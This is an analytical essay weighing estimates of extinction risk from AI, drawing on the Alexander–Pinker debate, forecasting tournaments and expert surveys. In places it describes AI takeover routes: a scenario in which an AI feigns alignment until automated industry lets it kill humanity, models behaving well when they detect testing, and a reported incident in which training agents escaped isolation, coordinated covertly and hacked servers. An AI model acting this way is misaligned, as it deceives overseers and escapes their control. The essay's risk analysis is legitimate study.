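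Alexander replied in an open letter that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his case depends on nothing more philosophical. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark, and others that found a similar general factor in rats and primates. He also cited a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans, because size isn't a single quantity either. People can argue over whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than both.

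Alexander has the stronger case about the trend. In 2022 Marcus noticed that the models of the day couldn't count three trophies on a table. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't overcome such failures, and they did. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), a Chinese summary of his letter. Anyone whose low estimate depended on the same two misjudgments should raise it.

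But we can't tell from the trend where progress will stop. Alexander expects it to level off eventually and says only that nobody has a compelling reason to place the limit just below human ability, which is also true of placing it far above. Pinker's point about experiments also holds. An AI that designs a new pathogen or chip still has to find out whether it works, which takes time and may attract attention. This is a reason to expect slower progress after AI overtakes people, and so more chances to intervene.

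Alexander's dates show how much the period matters. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge work arrives by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. He defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI with the goal of eliminating them. He gives a 25 percent chance that this point comes less than three years after AI reaches the 90 percent mark, a 50 percent chance that it comes within ten years and a 75 percent chance within fifty.

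Suppose the length of this gap does not depend on when it starts. Arrival by 2027 followed by a gap of under ten years has a probability of 12.5 percent, and arrival between 2027 and 2034 followed by a gap of under three years adds 6.25 percentage points. The chance of passing the point of no return is therefore at least 19 percent by 2037 and at least 56 percent by 2095.

| Period | Chance of passing the point of no return, at least | Chance that AI then kills everyone, for a total below 5% |
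|---|---|---|
| To 2037 | 19% | at most 27% |
| To 2095 | 56% | at most 9% |

So a person can accept Alexander's dates, think that an AI in this position would have a one in four chance of killing everyone, and still defend a figure just under 5 percent for the next decade. The same person's estimate for the period to the end of the century would be far above 5 percent. Doubt about timing can't lower that longer-term estimate much, unless it is doubt that such AI will ever exist.

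IT之家 reports that Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at 20 percent in June 2026. In his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) gives Alexander's range as one in five to one in three and points out that Alexander has set no dates. He calls such odds "moods with decimal points", a phrase quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the dispute. That objection would apply equally to an estimate of 1 percent. Someone could also call most doom scenarios preposterous and still see a 4 percent, or even an 8 percent, chance that one of the others comes true. The dispute over capability does not help decide whether the risk is below 5 percent, because both men could be right about how intelligence works and still disagree widely about what a very capable AI would do.

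### What would it want?

Alexander's point of no return concerns what an AI could do if it wanted to. Pinker's second main objection, as IT之家 summarizes it, is that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. His main example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which sacrifices humanity to make more. He argues that people evolved to compete for status and territory, whereas engineers choose what an AI learns and have no reason to teach it to conquer anyone.

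Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medalist, used to rely on a similar argument. In an unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, now describes the arguments he made then as little more than first-layer ones, meaning objections that come to mind immediately and have had standard answers for years. He asks people who dismiss the risk on such grounds to learn those answers and reply to them.

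One standard answer is that AI needn't hate people to kill them. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, explains that the paperclip example was always meant to show this. A system that pursues almost any large project will need energy, materials and protection from being switched off. People also use energy and materials, and they can threaten to switch the system off. On this view, a desire to dominate could come from planning alone, whatever the plan was for, without engineers having to put it in.

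Yudkowsky and Soares build on this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers don't write an AI's goals in code. They train it first to predict text, adjusting a huge quantity of numbers whenever it predicts wrongly, and then to give answers that people approve of. Soares calls this growing an AI. In an interview with Persuasion, he described a system that in some sense knew what its users wanted but did something else, and suggested thinking of such systems as strange alien organisms. Many different goals could lead to the same good answers in training, and developers can't yet inspect the AI to find out which one they have produced. They can correct a weak AI when it misbehaves, but they may not get a second attempt with one that is more powerful than they are.

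The argument is a good account of how a disaster might happen, but it concludes that one is almost certain, and critics say the evidence for this is missing. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, writes that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a string of thought experiments instead. Soares's misbehaving system is evidence that training doesn't instill exactly the intended goals, but most people who expect AI to turn out well also expect some misbehavior. They disagree with Soares over whether the remaining errors will be tolerable, and an AI ignoring a user's request is little evidence either way.

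Defenders of a low figure often answer that ordinary training might be enough to give AI acceptable goals. The blogger who arrived at 2.6 percent put the chance of this at 70 percent, and current models provide some support, since they mostly do what people ask. But someone can be optimistic about training and still think the total risk is high. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira interviewed Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who thinks technical alignment work is going better than expected but whose p(doom) is 25 percent. People may have good alignment methods and not use them, or may use an obedient AI for a terrible purpose.

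Pessimists also point out that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence that the field as a whole trusts. Christiano, for one, expects people to lose control permanently if they build it without much more robust methods. How much the lack of a plan should raise an estimate depends on how likely it would be if alignment were easy. Engineers often solve a problem only when they have the machine in front of them, so researchers might well lack a plan today even if alignment is easy. If they lack one in nearly every world where alignment is hard and in half of those where it is easy, the lack of a plan is about twice as likely in the hard worlds. That at most doubles the odds of extinction, which raises an estimate of 1 percent to about 2 and one of 3 percent to slightly under 6.

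Gowers declines to argue for any particular position because he is far too uncertain. He notes that in some circles a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view, and admits that he avoided the subject partly because he feared being convinced. He then agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried he should be. Supporters of the 5 percent floor appeal to the same ignorance, but Gowers treats it as a reason to study the question and makes no claim about which estimates are too low.

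### How hard is it to kill everyone?

An AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would still need to be able to do it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the most detailed case that this would be hard. The four computer scientists, one of them a vice president at Google, were responding to a May 2023 statement in which leading researchers called for making the prevention of extinction by AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, but still consider extinction by a rogue one "extremely unlikely".

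Richards and colleagues begin with how species have died out in the past. Greater intelligence was rarely the cause. In the Late Devonian, hundreds of millions of years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. When one species does destroy another, it does so by competing for the same resources, hunting it or ruining its environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI today can't do any of these.

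Their best point is that AI depends on human work. People mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and lay the cables, and without them every AI system would soon stop. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and protect the people it needs, much as we have reason to protect the plants that supply our oxygen. It could do without us only after someone had automated mining, shipping, power, chip-making, construction and the logistics between them. Robots are improving much more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and each stage would give people a chance to stop. Pinker makes the same argument in his November reply. According to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance, while Alexander expects people to hand that power over.

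The argument is strong for the next few years, but it will fail once robots can do the work an AI needs people for. Companies want to automate mines, factories and warehouses to save money, whether or not some future AI would benefit. An AI that needs people only until the robots are ready has a reason to wait, and waiting looks the same as good behavior. The fictional AI in "AI 2027" behaves this way. Alexander helped to write this 2025 scenario, and Pinker quotes it as an example of what he finds hard to believe. The AI appears to be aligned, cures most diseases and covers the land with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

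The scenario includes a solution to each of the practical difficulties, but it is so detailed that it is unlikely to happen as written. It is more useful as a check on what Richards and colleagues have established. They have shown that extinction would require automated industry first, and that such industry doesn't exist and is not in sight, but not that it is unlikely this century. Their Devonian example also partly undermines their case, because plants killed most of the species on Earth without hunting anything or intending any harm, and an automated economy that no longer needed breathable air or farmland could in principle do the same.

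Richards and colleagues accept that an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill enormous numbers of people, but reply that governments can refuse to give it that control. They are less convincing on persuasion. An AI might talk people into building the power stations or firing the weapons, and they propose to counter this with public education and software like that used against phishing emails. They add that trying to predict how a superintelligence would manipulate people doesn't lead to any concrete defense, which may be true but is no reason to expect the manipulation to fail.

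They also suggest that most AI researchers can't believe in the danger, since few of them want to bomb data centers or ban advanced chips. Hubinger is a clear counterexample, as someone who believes in the danger and still works at Anthropic. People oppose drastic measures for many reasons, including that the measures might not work.

Someone who thinks AI may well take over can still put the risk of extinction below 5 percent, because killing everyone is difficult. If a takeover has a 10 percent chance, and one takeover in three would leave nobody alive, the risk of extinction is 3.3 percent. But survivors of the first attack would still be at the AI's mercy, so the one-in-three estimate has to cover the following decades too.

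A low estimate has to cover every route to extinction, but critics usually discuss only one or two. Gowers describes a 2025 paper in which Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman try to classify the ways AI might kill everyone and give example scenarios for each class. On receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Such a classification helps prevent omissions. Someone whose 1 percent covers only a rogue superintelligence may never have considered people using AI to design a plague, although bioterrorism is one of the few AI dangers that Pinker takes seriously. But a scenario shows only that a route is conceivable, so a longer list raises a careful estimate only if some of the new entries are likely enough to matter.

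### The Hugging Face break-in

Both sides now cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was training a swarm of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Singal recounts that the agents got out, found ways to communicate and coordinate that OpenAI hadn't anticipated, and hacked both OpenAI's own infrastructure and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and tools. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. Around the end of September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model, because of safety concerns.

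Pessimists see this as a small version of what they had predicted, with AI systems evading their makers and working together toward something nobody asked for. Optimists can reply that nobody died, that the victim discovered the attack and that the company later held back a product. Their reply draws on the fourth argument for a low figure, that AI will cause smaller disasters before it can cause extinction, and that people will respond to them. The break-in offers some support for this argument, although the company was a weak safeguard, since it learned what its own agents had done from the victim.

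The same event can reasonably raise one person's estimate and lower another's, even if they agree about what it means. Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the first, AI is easy to control. In the second, it is hard to control but gives early warnings that people can act on. In the third, it is hard to control and gives no warning, because the dangerous systems show no sign of danger until they can win. An incident like the one in July is most likely in the second.

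| | Easy to control | Hard, with warnings | Hard, without warnings | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 0.5% | 10% | 50% | |
| Chance of such an incident | 10% | 60% | 10% | |
| Optimist before | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Optimist after | 64% | 34% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Pessimist before | 20% | 30% | 50% | 28% |
| Pessimist after | 8% | 72% | 20% | 17% |

The optimist had thought that AI was probably easy to control, so the break-in raises the optimist's estimate of the risk. The pessimist had feared a hostile AI that gave no warning, and lowers their estimate because the break-in makes a world with warnings more likely. The gap between them shrinks from 26 percentage points to 13. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks that people will ignore the warnings would put the risk in the middle column far above 10 percent. In that case, the break-in would raise nearly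 everyone's estimate.

A simple test of whether people treat such events fairly is whether an incident and a quiet period would move their estimate in opposite directions. Before the summer, the optimist in the table gave an incident a 14 percent chance and the pessimist gave it 25 percent. If an incident would raise the optimist's estimate to 4.5 percent, a quiet summer has to lower it, in this case to 1.9 percent. A quiet summer has to raise the pessimist's estimate to about 32 percent. People whose estimate would rise after an escape and also after a year without one are not using the evidence, and neither are people who find both reassuring.

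Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against the pessimists in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are not neutral, since they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose work, by their own account, critics say will destroy the world. If a story of doom fits good and bad behavior equally well, behavior has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't support the story. A reader of the essay objected that it is wrong to accept only empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky had long ago answered people who do. The reader has a point, because a sound argument can justify a belief before any test is possible. But then the argument has to justify the high figure by itself, and its supporters can't also count the break-in as confirmation.

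### From today's models to superintelligence

Hubinger called the risk from present models low in the same week that he put the risk for the decade above 10 percent. The two estimates are consistent, and most people on both sides would agree with him about present models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not have killed everyone even if that had been their goal. The two sides disagree about how much the behavior of such systems reveals about much stronger ones.

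*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, recommends that analysts examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately, and gives an example from 1942. Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction throughout the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether such a reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. Their colleagues tested the bomb in 1945.

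That calculation was worth far more than 11 to 1, because the laws that govern a small nuclear reaction also govern a large one. Nobody has an equation that predicts, from how a company trained an AI system, what goals the system will have once it is smarter than its makers. Without a result like Bethe's for AI, optimists can't justify one in a million, nor can pessimists justify 99 percent.

What remains is evidence from current systems, and its value depends on how much superintelligence will resemble them. Let c be the probability that it will be similar enough for today's evidence to apply. Suppose someone starts at 10 percent, and years of excellent results with current models would bring the risk down to 1 percent if they apply, but leave it at 10 percent if they don't. The total is then

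1% × c + 10% × (1 − c)

If c is 50 percent, the total risk is 5.5 percent. A total below 5 percent requires at least 56 percent confidence that the results carry over, and a total of 2 percent requires 89 percent confidence. The same calculation applies to bad results. If they would raise the risk to 40 percent where they apply, the total is 25 percent when c is 50 percent, but only 13 percent when c is 10 percent.

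There are decent reasons to put c fairly high. AI has improved in steps, and at each step researchers can check whether the methods that worked on the last model still work on the next. Alexander makes a version of this argument about capability. He expects the process that produced GPT-6 to produce its successors, and if he is right, it would be odd to assume that nothing about their behavior carries over. The main reason to keep c low is that the check may stop working. Researchers can tell that a model has behaved well because they understand what it did, and they will understand less of what models do as models become more capable than they are. A model that detects it is being tested also has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals are.

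Some predictions can be checked before then. In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers, a claim that Homeland Security News Wire calls extraordinary. He said that this could happen, not that it would, so a year without such a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong. It would still be slight evidence against the view that such capabilities will arrive very soon, and anyone who based a ten-year risk estimate on that timeline should lower that estimate a little. It should barely change the estimate of someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 and fears what it will do.

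## How well can anyone judge the probability of rare events?

Nobody can calculate the risk from AI as Bethe and his colleagues calculated the risk from the bomb, so every estimate depends on someone's judgment. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out that assessing even hazards with plentiful statistics, such as driving, requires judgment at some point. There are no statistics on extinction by AI. How far we should trust a 1 percent estimate therefore depends partly on how well people judge such small chances, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

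### When people are almost certain

In 1977 the same three psychologists published *Knowing with Certainty*, which reports the best-known experiments on extreme confidence. Participants chose between two answers to a question, such as which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and then stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they should have been wrong about once in a thousand answers, but they were wrong 10 to 20 percent of the time. They were also willing to bet money on their stated odds, so they seem to have meant them.

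The finding that people who are 99.9 percent sure are wrong at least one time in ten doesn't by itself mean that someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent should say 10 percent or more. The questions had only two possible answers, so a participant who rejected the right one gave the wrong one. Someone who wrongly rejects the case for alarm about AI may still survive, so the chance of that mistake is only an upper limit on what it adds to the risk.

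Overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. The psychologist Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed a theory of when it appears, disappears or turns into underconfidence. Suppose someone judges which of two German cities is larger by whether they have a famous football team. The rule works well on pairs drawn at random, but badly on pairs an experimenter picked because they are surprising. The question of AI extinction is probably more like the surprising pairs, since it wasn't drawn at random and people argue about it because the usual rules of thumb give conflicting answers.

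Some people judge their own uncertainty well. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* contrasts weather forecasters with the experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who were often confident about events that didn't happen. When weather forecasters give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. Forecasters, bridge players and oddsmakers all learn quickly and repeatedly whether they were right, but people who estimate the risk of extinction get no such feedback.

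### When people overstate small chances

By contrast, *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarizes evidence that people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1. One cause is the end-of-scale effect. Suppose ten people judge a risk that is really 0.1 percent. Nine get it right, and the tenth carelessly answers 10 percent. Their average is about 1.1 percent, or about eleven times the true risk. Nobody can make an equally large mistake in the other direction, because a probability can't be below zero.

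The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning. In that format, the median for extinction by AI was 1 in 30 million.

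The format and the examples changed together, so it isn't clear which lowered the answers. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller for experts, who mostly had an opinion beforehand, and for skilled forecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates a thousandfold. The same commenter thought 0.1 percent sounds like a low risk and 1 in 1,000 like a high one, although they are the same number.

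Whether a 1 percent estimate is likely to be too low or too high depends on how the person reached it. Someone who chose it after studying the arguments for doom and becoming convinced that they fail is in much the same position as the 1977 participants, and the number is probably too low. Someone with no real opinion may say 1 percent because it is the smallest whole number on the scale, and the research on rare events suggests that this answer is too high. An answer of 5 or 10 percent from such a person may also be too high. The psychology therefore doesn't support a general rule that estimates under 5 percent are overconfident.

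### Telling 1 percent from 5 percent

A forecaster's record could in principle show whether they can judge the probability of rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many independent events a 1 percent chance, and a critic thinks each has a 5 percent chance. Each event that doesn't happen favors the forecaster's estimate by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1, while each event that happens favors the critic's by 5 to 1, so it takes about 39 events that don't happen to offset one that does.

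Say an onlooker wants evidence of 20 to 1 before taking a side. Evidence from separate questions multiplies, so its logarithms add up. If the critic is right, the number of questions needed on average is about

n = ln 20 / [0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99)] = 73

The term in square brackets is the average evidence from one question. If the forecaster is right, swapping the two rates in the calculation gives about 121 questions. At one such question a month, it would take about six years to show that the critic is right, or ten to show that the forecaster is.

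Human extinction can supply only one question, and survival would favor the 1 percent estimate by just that 1.04 to 1.

Ordinary forecasting contests give little help, because they hardly reward accuracy about small probabilities. Many use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. When an event doesn't happen, lowering the estimate from 5 to 1 percent improves the score from 0.0025 to 0.0001. When an event does happen, raising the estimate from 60 to 70 percent improves the score from 0.16 to 0.09, about thirty times as much. A person can therefore reach the top of the rankings without learning to tell 1 percent from 5 percent. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) notes that forecasters have shown their usefulness mainly for events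 with probabilities between about 5 and 95 percent, so the estimates in dispute lie just outside the range where anyone has a proven record.

### The 2022 tournament

The most ambitious attempt to get good estimates anyway was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them specialists in one of the risks. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons, criticized one another's and revised their numbers.

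Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction, so the institute offered participants money for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts, both of which it could measure sooner.

| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
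| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The groups differed most on AI, but both medians for extinction by AI were below 5 percent. At least half of the AI specialists therefore gave a figure that supporters of the 5 percent floor would call overconfident. Only the specialists' median for extinction from all causes was above 5 percent.

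The specialists' 3 percent may have been influenced by the tournament's background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5 percent. Participants may have hesitated to move far from that number. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, while only a fifth of the superforecasters did.

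In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

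Participants give a simpler explanation, that there wasn't much debate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asked whether the results should persuade more worried people to lower their estimates, and several participants described their experience in the discussion that followed on the site. One, whom the organizers had apparently counted as a superforecaster, denied being one and recalled that only about a third of the team took part in the tournament's discussion. A biologist couldn't persuade the superforecasters that engineered diseases were a serious danger, partly because the rules limited what anyone could say about making them. On AI, the biologist copied everyone else's predictions. A skeptical participant complained that most of the people worried about AI knew little about how it works.

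The strongest evidence for the low figures is that participants who were good at guessing other people's forecasts gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who guessed best put extinction from all causes at 0.4 percent, and the fifth who guessed worst put it at 7 percent. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1 percent and 32 percent. The paper suggests that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments best.

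That is possible, but the scoring may produce part of the pattern by itself, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If everyone simply guessed that the others agreed with them, the scores would measure how typical each person's opinion was. Someone whose own estimate was 1 percent would predict the superforecasters' answers almost perfectly, and someone at 32 percent would do badly, even if neither had understood any of the arguments.

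### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These were all questions about the near future, covering AI, energy technology, weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with the forecasts. AI had improved much faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters underestimated its progress more.

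| What AI achieved | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
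| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should now trust the experts more about AI, by perhaps 3 to 1. The four results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depend largely on how fast language models improve, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

The choice between these weights hardly matters for the 5 percent line. Averaging the experts' 3 percent with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent gives about 2.3 percent if the experts get 3 times the weight, and just under 3 percent if they get 65 times the weight. Even trusting the experts completely gives only 3 percent, so a critic who wants to use these results against low estimates has to argue that the experts were also too optimistic about extinction. The results give some reason to think so, since the experts had also underestimated AI.

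The institute also asked the superforecasters questions that partly show how much their figure would have risen with better information about AI. At the end of the tournament, their median estimate was only a 13 percent chance that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. When they assumed that AI this powerful, or a comparable economic transformation, would arrive by then, their estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 percent to 1 percent. A reader who thinks they were completely wrong about timing but trusts the rest of their reasoning would therefore estimate 1 percent. But a reader could fairly doubt the rest too, because people who didn't expect such AI may not have thought very hard about what it would do.

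Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, so neither consistently underestimated technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

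However, they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that current trends will continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. The same rule would predict that humanity will never die out, and that prediction would seem correct until extinction happened.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. This undercuts both the argument that the best forecasters gave the low figures and the claim that people who fear AI forecast badly. But with only 38 questions and such small differences in accuracy between the groups, even a real connection would have been hard to see.

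Forecasts of AI progress have since improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that a later set of median forecasts was close to the truth on four of five tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on such a sensitive test. People can evidently learn to predict AI's test scores after being wrong a few times, but they can't learn to predict extinction that way.

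### A longer argument between the two sides

The Forecasting Research Institute suspected that the tournament had covered too many subjects, so it organized a second, narrower debate in April and May 2023. The debate, reported in 2024 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a broader category than extinction.

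Again the two sides stayed far apart. The skeptics' median ended at about 0.1 percent and the worried group's at about 20 percent, both close to where they began. To move from 0.1 to 20 percent, a skeptic would need evidence about 250 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. The participants looked for events before 2030 that might provide some of that evidence. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected that learning the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

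The skeptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the distant future. When the organizers asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population and very low well-being along with extinction, the skeptics put the chance of a bad outcome from AI at about 30 percent and the worried group put it at about 40 percent. The skeptics apparently saw AI as dangerous, but they expected the world to change slowly, so that most of the danger would come after 2100. A critic of their 0.1 percent estimate therefore has to show that they were wrong about the speed of change, and the results on AI progress are good evidence that they were at least partly wrong.

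### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

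| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are for catastrophes, which wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Even in the rapid case, where the experts' figure is 10 percent, the risk of extinction this century is below 5 percent unless at least half of such catastrophes would kill everyone. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2.13 percent and the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38 percent, which implies that about 18 percent of such catastrophes would end in extinction. Applying that share to the experts' 10 percent gives an extinction risk of 1.8 percent. But most of those superforecasters didn't expect very powerful AI, and someone who fears an AI that hunts down survivors would use a much larger share.

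The panel also considered smaller disasters. The median superforecaster saw a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 percent and the public 35 percent. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about harm on this scale, which makes it harder to attribute their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk to general optimism about technology. Forecasts of these smaller disasters are also easier to check, and both groups gave such an event a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031.

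Harford reports that the AI systems in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing a tenth of the world's population at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 percent.

Sources disagree about how good these AI forecasters are. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says they are nearly as accurate as the best people and are improving quickly. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells the superforecasters' services, reports that AI hasn't matched the superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It adds that the professional forecasters at Metaculus, a prediction website, have beaten AI by a large margin in every quarterly contest there. Good Judgment would lose business if AI were as good as its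 forecasters, but it didn't produce the Metaculus results.

The dispute matters little for extinction, because these contests also consist of short-range questions. In addition, AI forecasters learned from what people have written, including the published estimates of AI risk, so their agreement with human forecasters is weak confirmation.

### Does skill at short range carry over?

The case for trusting superforecasters on extinction is that they look for base rates, consider several explanations and change their minds in small steps. In one three-year contest on world politics, thousands of ordinary forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percent on average, so people can learn to judge uncertain events. Combining many forecasts also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's.

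But in the same contest, most of the overconfidence was in the most confident forecasts. An error of three percentage points barely changes an estimate of 60 percent, but it turns 1 percent into 4. The superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, whereas the extinction question covered 78 years. Tetlock himself has doubted that anyone can forecast very far ahead, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

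Forecasters with good habits still need a base rate. A superforecaster who is asked whether a government will fall can look up how often such governments have fallen. For AI, the answer changes by a factor of more than a hundred depending on whether the base rate comes from the survival of *Homo sapiens* or the fate of other large animals, and no short-range contest has taught anyone which to choose. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, has the more modest hope that such forecasts will show how people's beliefs about the risk change over time. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run for decades. Economists can also compare those surveys with actual inflation, which nobody will be able to do for extinction.

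Forecasters with excellent records also disagree. Samotsvety, a small team that has done very well in forecasting contests, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent, provided that no other catastrophe comes first. Another group of nine expert forecasters, cited by the Irish Times, gave a 30.5 percent chance in 2023 that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200. These questions are broader than extinction by 2100, but the differences in wording can hardly explain the whole gap between these estimates and the 0.38 percent given by the superforecasters of 2022. Since forecasters with good records have given both 25 percent and less than 1 percent, a good record isn't a reason to prefer either estimate. The forecasters differ mostly in what they believe about AI, and the superforecasters have already been wrong about how fast it would progress.

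## What do expert surveys show, and how much should they move an estimate?

Forecasters with good records disagree, so one might turn to the people who build AI. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the field's leading conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results of the first survey. Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a median chance of 5 percent to a long-run outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

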